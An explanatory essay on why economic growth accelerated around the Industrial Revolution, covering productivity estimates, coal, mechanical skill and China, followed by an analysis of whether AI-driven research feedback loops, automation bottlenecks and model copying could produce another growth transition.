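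Deirdre McCloskey thinks values changed first, as people came to respect merchants and inventors. She argues largely by elimination, since trade, coal and secure property had all existed elsewhere without producing modern growth.

The size of the market may also have mattered, because people can specialize only if enough customers want what they make. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) reports that the cost of moving goods by road fell by about 40% between 1750 and 1820. England also had 1,400 miles of navigable rivers by 1760, and builders added 2,600 miles of canals over the next 70 years.

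### When English productivity began to rise

These explanations date the decisive change differently, so it helps to know when growth began. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much people produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because land was limited, so a smaller population earned more per person. Bouscasse and his colleagues measured this effect using the Black Death of 1348, which killed about a third of the population for reasons unrelated to wages or technology. In their simplest model, wages are proportional to A/L^0.7, where A is productivity and L is the number of workers. If the population halves, wages rise by 62% even though productivity hasn't changed. If the population then recovers and wages end up 20%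 higher than they were before the fall, productivity has risen by 20%.

By 1630, England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300, so three centuries had brought no lasting gain in productivity. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above the level implied by the earlier relationship between population and wages.

The full model adds capital and allows land to become less important after 1760. Productivity growth in this model is about zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2% a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double. The published version, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), also dates the start of growth to 1600.

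The date is uncertain. In the simplest model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680, which leaves about a one in four chance that it began around the time of the Glorious Revolution or later. The researchers estimated this first break from the data but set the second at 1810 themselves, so their results don't show exactly when growth sped up again.

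In Gregory Clark's earlier series, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and his colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Allen's figures for farming show an even larger rise. The Bouscasse series fits better with other evidence, including the long decline in farming's share of workers that began around 1600.

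If the date is right, the Glorious Revolution and the famous machines of the eighteenth century came too late to start growth. Allen's explanation can't explain the start of growth either, because he argues that the high wages that rewarded invention were a result of growth in the seventeenth century. The explanation from Acemoglu and his co-authors fits the date better, since they argue that trade came first and political change followed. But productivity growth did not rise sharply after either the Civil War of the 1640s or the Glorious Revolution.

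Several possible causes came early enough to explain when growth began. By then, Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, serfdom had disappeared, and books had become much cheaper. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of foreign trade. The productivity figures include the effects of trade and better laws as well as new techniques, so we cannot use them to separate these causes. Changes in values also fit the date reasonably well, but it is hard to say when growth should have begun if they caused it, so the date is only a weak test of such explanations.

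### Why growth lasted

Growth had begun and then faded before the Industrial Revolution. Historians describe long periods of prosperity in ancient Greece and Rome, in the Islamic world, and in China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279). England in 1700 might have been enjoying another such period.

Bouscasse and colleagues show how this could happen in a Malthusian economy. Steady productivity growth raises wages until the resulting population growth lowers them just as fast. The wage at which the two effects balance is proportional to e^(μ/(αγ)), where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. When α is 0.49 and γ is 0.09, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% a decade raises it about fourfold. Population responds so slowly that a shock takes more than a century to fade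 by half, so people could be prosperous for generations before growth stopped and wages drifted back down.

Coal helped England avoid that outcome. Work animals, people and firewood all needed land to supply food, fodder or trees. The economic historian Tony Wrigley estimated how much energy England and Wales used:

| Year | Total energy (petajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 11% |
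| 1700 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 92% |

Replacing the energy from coal in 1850 would have taken about 75 times as much wood as people burned in 1700. This is the strongest evidence for Pomeranz's argument about coal. But coal already supplied half the energy in 1700, long before steam engines were widely used, because people burned it for heat.

As coal replaced land, land's importance in production (α) fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. Population growth then lowered wages less, and each improvement in productivity had a larger lasting effect. Assuming that land stayed equally important raises estimated productivity growth after 1800 from 5% to 16% a decade. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the economy's reduced dependence on land, as in Hansen and Prescott's model, where steady progress suddenly begins to raise living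 standards.

This complicates the search for what multiplied the pace of innovation. World population growth from 1200 to 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is within the margin of error of the English estimate before 1600. A rise from 0.4% to 5% is a twelvefold increase, and a rise to 16% is fortyfold. Hanson's speed-up of about 60 times isn't directly comparable, because it is for world output. But if we count the end of dependence on land separately, the rate at which people improved their methods may have risen by much less than 60 times.

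| Explanation | Could it have started growth around 1600? | How it could have kept growth going |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | Printing and literacy could have; the Royal Society, founded in 1660, was too late | It helped people improve existing inventions |
| High wages and cheap coal | Unlikely, since high wages followed earlier growth | They rewarded labour-saving machines |
| Coal and colonies | Coal possibly; England's American colonies were barely beginning | They replaced scarce land |
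| Property rights after 1688 | No | They encouraged investment |
| Values | Possibly, but the date is unclear | They made invention and trade respectable |
| Market size | Yes, since London and foreign trade were already growing | It allowed regions and workers to specialize |

### Skilled mechanics and low wages

Kelly and colleagues tested some of these explanations more directly by comparing England's 41 counties. They studied why some counties developed large textile industries between the 1760s and the 1830s and others did not. They suspected that mechanical skill was the main reason, because the new machines were hard to build. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1779, for instance, combined rollers, spindles and a moving carriage, and took him at least six years to develop.

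Nobody counted mechanics in the eighteenth century, so the researchers used the 1851 census. They looked at men aged 60 or over, most of whom had begun their apprenticeships by the late 1790s, and calculated what share of those born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers. This share, together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to nearby markets, accounts for about 70% of the variation in textile employment.

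A county with 10% more mechanics had about 21% more of its men working in textiles, and one with 10% higher wages had about 44% fewer. Literacy, banks and distance from coal predicted little. The published version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), reached the same conclusions.

Textile mills might have attracted or trained the mechanics, which would make the skill a result of industry. To check this, the researchers used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. They reasoned that fees would be lower where many skilled masters competed for apprentices. When they used these fees to predict the supply of mechanics, the relationship between skill and textiles remained.

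The wage result counts against Allen's theory that expensive labour encouraged people to use machines. Gloucestershire, which had high wages and few mechanics, dominated woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century but failed to mechanize. The industry moved to the West Riding of Yorkshire, where wages were lower and mechanics more common. Kelly and colleagues think people in areas with poor soil turned to manufacturing because farming paid badly, and some of them took up skilled metalwork.

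But Allen's argument is mainly about why Britain mechanized before other countries, which a comparison within England can't settle. Wages could have been high enough to make machines worthwhile throughout Britain, and the mills could then have gone wherever labour was cheapest. Kelly and colleagues reply that British labour was not really expensive, because better-fed workers produced more, and that skilled workers cost less in England than in France. Comparing counties also reveals little about the effects of national laws, colonies or a change in values, since all the counties shared them.

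The data are also limited. The census recorded what men were doing in 1851, decades after they had learned their trades. According to the blog post *The Last Crusade*, adequate eighteenth-century figures for skill and innovative industry do not exist. Data on apprenticeship fees help, but they cover only one trade and 41 counties.

Coal may have been important even though its effect appears weak. Early textile machines needed little power, and water supplied about 70% of industrial power in 1800, compared with 20% for coal. Coal mattered more as a source of heat for metalworking. Over centuries, ironworkers around Birmingham, steelmakers in Sheffield and watchmakers near Liverpool developed skills that others later used to build machines. Coal could therefore have helped the textile industry long before steam engines drove the mills.

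The county records also show how a transition can be hard to see in a national average. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, wages in industrial counties rose by 80% to 90%, while prices rose by about 50%. Lancashire's population more than quadrupled over the same period. These figures suggest that the total real earnings of its workers rose about fivefold, doubling roughly every 30 years. In farming counties, population grew by a quarter to a third but real wages fell, so total real earnings barely changed. This resembles Hanson's picture of a fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy.

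### Whether expert networks came first

The dates only partly support Hanson's view that networks of experts caused the transition. Price's figures show that journals were multiplying long before output took off, but the first ones appeared in 1665, probably several decades after productivity began to rise. Journals could have helped growth speed up later, but they are unlikely to have started it.

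Printing is a better candidate for what started the growth. Movable type spread across Europe after 1450, and many more people in England learned to read over the next two centuries. One study that Bouscasse and colleagues cite found that cities with printing presses grew much faster than otherwise similar cities. So a broad network of readers could have existed before growth began, even though specialist journals did not. But this makes Hanson's explanation less specific, and its supporters have to explain why printing took about 150 years to affect productivity.

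Much of the skill behind industry was also hard to put in writing. Coal varies greatly in chemistry, and furnace workers learned from experience how to keep a steady heat with the local kind. French governments tried to reproduce British steel throughout the eighteenth century and repeatedly failed. British artisans who moved to France helped establish new methods there. Apprenticeship and migration were therefore at least as important as letters and journals in spreading these skills.

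Craftsmen passed skills between industries. The Liverpool clockmaker John Wyke supplied tools to the potter Josiah Wedgwood and to James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine. Builders of early spinning machines hired watchmakers to make their gears, and large machine-building firms later took over the work. This fits Hanson's general idea that specialists increasingly shared improvements, but nobody has measured how much faster they shared them in 1750 than in 1600.

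### Population and the case of China

Britain industrialized before China, which is surprising if more people find more ideas. Around 1800, China had roughly 300 million people and Britain about 10 million. China also had a large internal market, linked by rivers and canals, and its people had invented printing and gunpowder centuries before Europeans used them.

Kremer's explanation is compatible with this because it treats Europe, Asia and Africa as one region. Europeans could build on Chinese inventions, so a larger Chinese population may have made an industrial revolution somewhere in the region more likely. His model gives no reason to expect it in China rather than Britain. Ideas that take centuries to spread can't help everyone equally during a transition that takes only a few centuries, so local conditions could decide where the transition begins.

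England's history shows that the number of people nearby was not enough to start productivity growth. The population was about the same in 1300 and 1630, but productivity was stagnant in 1300 and had probably begun to grow by 1630. By then the English had printed books and more foreign trade, and they could draw on ideas from a larger world. Connections between people may therefore have mattered as much as their number.

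Pomeranz's explanation for China is geographical. Its largest coalfields were in the north, far from the workshops of the Yangzi delta, and it had no equivalent of Britain's American colonies. Mokyr puts more weight on competition between European states, which allowed a thinker who had offended one ruler to find a patron elsewhere. China's government steered talented people toward studying classical texts for its examinations. Either or both explanations could be right. Because only Britain industrialized independently, comparing it with China can show that population, trade and invention were not enough, but not which missing condition was decisive.

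Song China had an earlier period of growth, but it faded, whereas Britain's continued. A theory that explains only how people begin to innovate faster does not explain this difference.

### Science as a new way to search

In Yudkowsky's terms, science could have changed how people searched for better designs. Scientific American gives the example of the steam engine. Mokyr argues that useful knowledge let people improve it systematically instead of by trial and error.

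Scientific theory appears to have had less influence early in the Industrial Revolution. In the late eighteenth century, the leading theorists of machines were French. Jean-Charles Borda published fundamental work on waterwheels in 1767, and Gaspard de Prony's engineering textbook of 1790 covered steam engines better than anything then available in English. British engineers mostly learned as apprentices, yet Britain led in building both waterwheels and steam engines. Kelly and colleagues conclude that formal engineering science did not become fully useful in practice until after 1850.

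Scientific methods had an earlier effect. The engineer John Smeaton ran careful experiments on waterwheels, and he and others greatly improved the wheels' efficiency without a complete theory of how they worked. Scientific research also helped indirectly. Robert Hooke and Christiaan Huygens worked on the balance spring partly to make a clock for use at sea. The spring made practical watches possible, and the watch trade trained people who later built textile machinery.

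Science therefore seems to have been one of several causes at first. Experiment and precise measurement changed how some people searched for improvements, but experimenters needed craftsmen who could build their designs. Scientific theory became more important later, and it better explains why growth continued into the late nineteenth century than why it began.

### No single invention

Few historians attribute the Industrial Revolution to one technical breakthrough. Thomas Newcomen had a working version of the obvious candidate, the steam engine, by about 1712, but steam did not overtake water as a source of industrial power until around 1830. Newcomen could not make his engine work properly until he got help from craftsmen near Birmingham. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly, and he too made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in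 1774.

Other inventions also needed years of work by people besides the inventor. Cort patented his method for making wrought iron in 1783 and 1784, but the ironmaster Richard Crawshay had to experiment for years before he could sell the iron at a price and quality customers would accept. Crompton's first mule had 20 to 30 spindles. Other mechanics rebuilt it in iron and connected it to water power, and within a few years a single machine could drive 400 spindles.

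Kelly and colleagues describe the Industrial Revolution as a long process that depended on the circumstances of the time. They do not attribute it to great inventors or to any other single cause, and they explicitly reject the claim that low wages and mechanical skill caused it.

The steam engine is therefore not a precedent for one invention, such as a sufficiently capable AI, causing the next transition by itself. If the next transition resembles the Industrial Revolution, the invention will need other technologies, skilled people and a large market, and growth may not speed up until decades after the invention first works. One transition can't rule out a different pattern, however. An invention could have a much faster effect if, unlike eighteenth-century machines, it also supplied the skills needed to improve and use it.

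## Whether the same causes are at work today

Some of the causes proposed for past transitions no longer operate. People still find and share ideas, but in rich countries extra output no longer leads to extra people, and the end of the last ice age was a one-time event. AI could restore the link between output and invention, because people could spend extra output on AI systems that do research instead of waiting for more human researchers to grow up.

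### More research for each new idea

According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the link between output and population broke in about 1880. Since 1900, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up. Growth should have accelerated if ideas had stayed equally easy to find, because the number of researchers grew exponentially for most of that time.

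In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists measured how much harder the search for new ideas has become. They defined research productivity as the growth that a given amount of research brings. Their main result, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

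Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. World population was growing by about 1% a year by 2020, so research effort can keep up this pace only while a rising share of people become researchers, and that share can't rise forever. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from the same study that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%. If research effort grew only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, technology would eventually improve by about 0.3% a year and take more than 200 years to double.

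Without AI, the feedback explanation predicts slower growth instead of another acceleration. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason, and Hanson reached a similar conclusion in his posts about shrinking populations.

### When more researchers make growth accelerate

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. Ideas would raise output, output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would find more ideas. The number of computers also grows much faster than the number of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

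A closed loop doesn't guarantee accelerating growth, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the number of researchers rises. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to:

A^(φ−1)·R^λ

The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps further research, as in the formula Kremer took from Jones. The exponent λ, which corresponds to ψ in that formula, measures how much extra research adds. When φ is below one, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last, so growth slows if R stays fixed.

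Suppose instead that better technology increases funding for research, so that R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Growth accelerates if φ + λ is above one and slows if below one.

If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by about 15%, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. After ten doublings, technology is improving four times as fast. If the first doubling takes ten years, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 77 years, though physical limits would intervene long before then. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%, and after ten doublings it has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. A modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

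The same condition can be written as λ/(1−φ) > 1. The left-hand side is the return to research, or the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Bloom's figure for the American economy is 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about 25%. Because 0.32 is below 1, a loop that ran through technology alone would die out.

### Buying workers as well as researchers

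The result changes if AI can also do ordinary work. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A·K^β, where K is everything the economy can build more of by investing, including AI workers. If the economy doubles both K and its research effort, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(β+0.32). Growth accelerates when that factor is more than two, which requires β above 0.68.

| What investment can increase | β | Eventual rise in output when inputs and research double |
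|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machines | 0.3 | 1.5 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with some inputs fixed | 0.8 (illustrative) | 2.2 times |
| Everything used in production | 1 | 2.5 times |

The first row uses the weight Erdil and Besiroglu give to capital in another of their models. It fits Davidson's account of the industrial era, in which people could accumulate machines and technology but not workers, so growth stayed roughly constant. The lower rows apply only if AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work.

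The Foundation for American Innovation objects that such models are extremely sensitive to their assumptions, since a slightly different exponent can make growth explode instead of fade. This is a fair criticism of models that need β to be exactly one, but here any value above 0.68 is enough. The essay's better point is that there is no reason to expect 0.32 to hold in an economy with vastly more researchers. If it fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9, and a shortage of land, energy or raw materials could easily keep it below that.

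The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a larger workforce would do as much as these models suggest. People who move from poor countries to the United States quickly close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans, using the skills they already had. Technology and institutions therefore seem to matter more than the number of workers. This is good evidence against expecting much from copied workers alone, but weaker evidence against expecting much from copied researchers, who could improve the technology.

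Erdil and Besiroglu answer part of this with a model in which technology doesn't improve. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, if an AI that does one person's work costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000. At a saving rate of 20%, that cost limit is about $15,000.

They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000 as well, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That guess is very uncertain, and the estimate covers computing power and electricity but not a robot body. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save its entire output to grow that fast. By this calculation, cheap enough AI workers could produce explosive growth without any new ideas, but whether they will be that cheap is an open question.

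### Loops that strengthen each other

The return to research differs between fields, and progress in one field can help another. Better chips make it easier to develop software, for example, and better software helps engineers design chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these links as well as the loop through output.

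Suppose the yearly improvement in each of two fields rises with the 0.7 power of its own level and the 0.2 power of the other's. When both levels double, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87. That is less than double, so percentage growth slows. If automation strengthens the link between the fields, raising the 0.2 exponent to 0.4, the factor becomes 2^1.1, or about 2.14, and percentage growth accelerates, though neither field's growth could have accelerated alone.

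In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They matched the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, but they assumed the full automation of software research. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the loop is strong enough while people still do part of the research.

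The link from output to research also depends on investors. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investment pays for most of their spending. If investors lost confidence, research could slow even while AI continued to improve.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Economists' main objection is that the work AI cannot do will limit the benefits of the work it can. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls tasks like that decision weak links, and argues that growth will not accelerate until AI can do the vast majority of them.

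Suppose the steps of a research project must be done one after another. If AI does some of them instantly, the rest still take as long as before.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Days left | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first half only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Modest results from AI so far could therefore be followed by a large acceleration or reflect permanent limits.

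History gives the objection some support. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that machines' productivity at individual tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' did. About half of past economic growth came from automation, according to a summary of their work in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Yet growth in income per person did not speed up over this period. Machines kept taking over tasks and improving at them, but slower productivity growth in other tasks held back overall growth.

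Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. As the table above shows, if the share of work left to people halves every year, the greatest possible speed-up doubles every year. But if that share stops falling at 10%, research never becomes more than ten times faster.

Both sides can accept this arithmetic, so they mostly disagree about how quickly automation will advance and whether it will stop. The results vary widely even within Jones and Tonetti's paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects even faster growth because he thinks automation will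 come sooner.

The Foundation for American Innovation adds that people may prefer that humans do some work even when machines could. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour plus tips. This preference could keep many people employed, and it might limit the share of income people spend on automated goods. It is less of an obstacle to research, since few customers care whether a person or a machine designed their battery.

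### AI as a new process of search

Yudkowsky's explanation depends on changes in the process that searches for better designs. AI companies are now using AI to help build its successors, which would be such a change if the AI did enough of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents, AI systems that can write and edit whole files on their own. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers compare such tools to modern programming languages, which also made programmers faster without taking over their work.

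Most of the measurements come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in showing that their products work. The first figure below comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the others. METR is an organization that tests AI systems.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80%, up from under 5% before the preview of its coding agent | Anthropic |
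| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Researchers' estimates of their own productivity gain | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| How often the AI's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power used to run AI coding tools | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
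| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an engineer with an AI agent may write more code than a problem needs. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR study, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. Those tools were much weaker than the ones available in 2026, so the study is little guide to the effect of AI tools today, but it is a reason to distrust unchecked estimates.

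The results on research decisions matter more for Yudkowsky's theory, because choosing what to try next is part of the search. If AI could only carry out people's plans, human judgement would remain a weak link. But Anthropic designed and ran this comparison, and other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies. In Si and colleagues (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both AI's choice of research and its execution.

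METR has also tested AI on a real project outside the companies. Programmers had competed to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models the already improved program and let each spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four 1% gains. The models have made only small contributions so far.

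One interpretation is that AI finds the easy improvements and then runs out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches works quickly at first, then leaves the rest of the tree to people. On this view, NanoGPT was a hard test because earlier programmers had already found most of the easy improvements. A more capable AI could reach higher, so progress depends on how many new improvements each increase in capability makes possible.

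### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This happens if three quantities multiply to more than one:

- the return to research on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into a capable AI
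- how much better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities
- how much greater capabilities raise research effort

Algorithms have improved so quickly that each year developers need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same result. Research inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about one. This is far above the 0.32 for the whole American economy, and helps explain why economists take a loop within AI research more seriously than one within research in general.

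The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capabilities by combining results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey about another recent model, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If that is also true of Opus 4.8, and AI did not help researchers at all in February 2025, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A gain within METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times would be only 2% to 4% per point.

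They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models may help more per point than older ones did. But the 9% overstates the gain in one way, because making people faster at their work doesn't produce more computing power for experiments.

The threshold is no more certain than the gain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because researchers count different things as algorithmic progress. If the true figure were 10 and research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then exceed the threshold, but the twofold gain would not. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the loop is too weak, but a higher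 but still plausible estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse that conclusion if Anthropic's staff are right about their productivity.

A loop that passed the threshold could still stall. Suppose training an AI involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can check an improvement using few resources.

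Experiments are another likely bottleneck. According to one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. More AI researchers would compete for the same computers. Many improvements to algorithms also work well only on large systems, so they may bring little benefit until companies build more computing capacity.

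Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related problem. In the simplest model of self-improvement, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and past growth rates show whether the extra researchers can improve the algorithms enough to sustain the process. But if one experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next, a thousand researchers may learn little more than a hundred. This constraint makes λ smaller in the condition for accelerating growth.

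Faster AI research also might not speed up the rest of the economy. An AI might become excellent at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, without improving much at running a hospital. Yudkowsky could still count that as a new search process, but it would not start a growth mode in Hanson's sense unless it helped people improve most other kinds of work.

### Copying trained models as a new way to spread innovations

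Experts still work in networks, and they share results faster than they did in the eighteenth century. Yet research productivity in the United States has fallen steadily, so faster communication has not been enough to speed up growth. If Hanson is right, another transition needs a new way of spreading innovations, and copying trained AI models could be one.

An apprentice takes years to learn a master's skills and may learn them badly, whereas a company can copy a trained model with all its skills intact. Perfect copying would remove the loss of skills in Henrich's model of cultural learning, so even a small group with enough computers could keep every skill the AI had.

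Trained models also resemble the seeds that Hanson thinks spread farming innovations, because people can use them without understanding how they were made. But farmers could improve a variety themselves by saving seeds from their best plants. Someone who uses an AI through a company's website usually can't alter it, and what it learns while helping one customer doesn't automatically reach the others.

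If only a few companies can improve a model, copying it spreads finished skills widely but leaves out the many small improvements by users that Hanson thinks matter most. Copying would be much more powerful if models learned permanently from their work and shared what they learned. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI that updates itself while in use as a possible future discovery.

There is little sign so far that copying has sped up improvement throughout the economy. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice gradual gains, but a new way to spread innovations across the economy should eventually produce larger gains than these.

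A long delay would still fit Hanson's account, in which a small, fast-growing sector eventually overtakes the old economy. AI companies' revenue has been doubling in under eight months, so AI could be such a sector. But most such sectors stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could stall too, if the wider economy grew too slowly to support AI companies and they ran out of money to invest.

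### When the causes came from outside

If the past accelerations had separate causes, they may give no basis for predicting another. Steadier weather or stronger seasons may have determined when people could farm, and coal helped Britain escape its shortage of land. Neither factor makes a further acceleration more likely now. A 250-fold speed-up caused partly by climate would also be no guide to how much AI could speed up growth.

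On this view, AI might still cause a transition, but we would have to judge its effects directly rather than infer them from the size or spacing of earlier jumps. Davidson argues that we shouldn't treat the absence of a shared cause as evidence of stability. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and if we don't understand why, 120 years of steady growth is too short to rule out another acceleration. He calls this the ignorance story. It supports keeping an open mind, but it gives us no basis for predicting AI's effects.

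The Foundation for American Innovation cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon as an example of how separate causes might work. He finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. A productivity level of 100 that gains two points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% after 50 years. In Philippon's data, the yearly gain itself increased three times, first sometime between 1650 and 1700, then around 1830 and again around 1930. He links such increases to technologies with many uses, such as electricity.

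The essay predicts that AI will raise the yearly gain again. The growth rate would rise and then slowly decline, as it would have after each earlier break. This pattern requires a new technology each time but no feedback that makes growth accelerate on its own. Philippon's data begin long after farming started, so they can't show whether the older transitions worked this way.

Outside conditions can also prevent an acceleration, as institutions may have done in much of the world before 1700. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. Electricity shortages could have a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could stop explosive growth, but only if governments around the world kept it in place despite strong incentives to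 allow AI.

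## What each explanation predicts about the next transition

In 2008 Hanson used the earlier transitions to forecast another one. He expected it within about a century, with a changeover of a few years at most and a new doubling time of between a week and a month. He didn't know what had caused the earlier transitions, so whether we should believe his forecast depends largely on whether we can learn much about the future from a pattern with no known cause.

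### Forecasting from a pattern nobody can explain

Yudkowsky doubted that a trend would survive a change in its causes, and illustrated this with Moore's Law. In his book with Hanson, he added that a trend can fail even without a large change in its causes. House prices, for example, rose for a long time and then fell, though the forces behind them had not changed much.

Hanson replied that every comparison has to ignore some features, and gave the example of a hammer. We need its length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its length and conductivity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Its colour matters for neither, though it does matter to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall. For growth, he trusted economists' ideas because thousands of researchers had tested them on other growing systems.

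Yudkowsky replied that we have to ask where such ideas come from. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We might know that other people who drank it died, or we might know how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. Both support the prediction, but only knowing how the poison works would help with a poison that nobody has drunk before.

Hanson's appeal to economists also supports his forecast less than it seems to. Economists have tested ideas such as diminishing returns on many industries and countries, but his forecast assumes that growth speeds up by a similar factor each time. They can't have already tested that pattern if he was the first to model it, and he wrote in his paper on growth modes that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled history as a sequence of exponential modes before.

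In *Parsing The Parable*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson wrote that outside and inside views are usually about equally valuable, and that his forecast took only one of the possible outside views. He added that uncertainty makes causal forecasts less reliable too, because the forecaster has to pick a few factors and guess their values. Yudkowsky later complained, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that people use the phrase to cut off arguments. Hanson replied that the two views differ only in degree.

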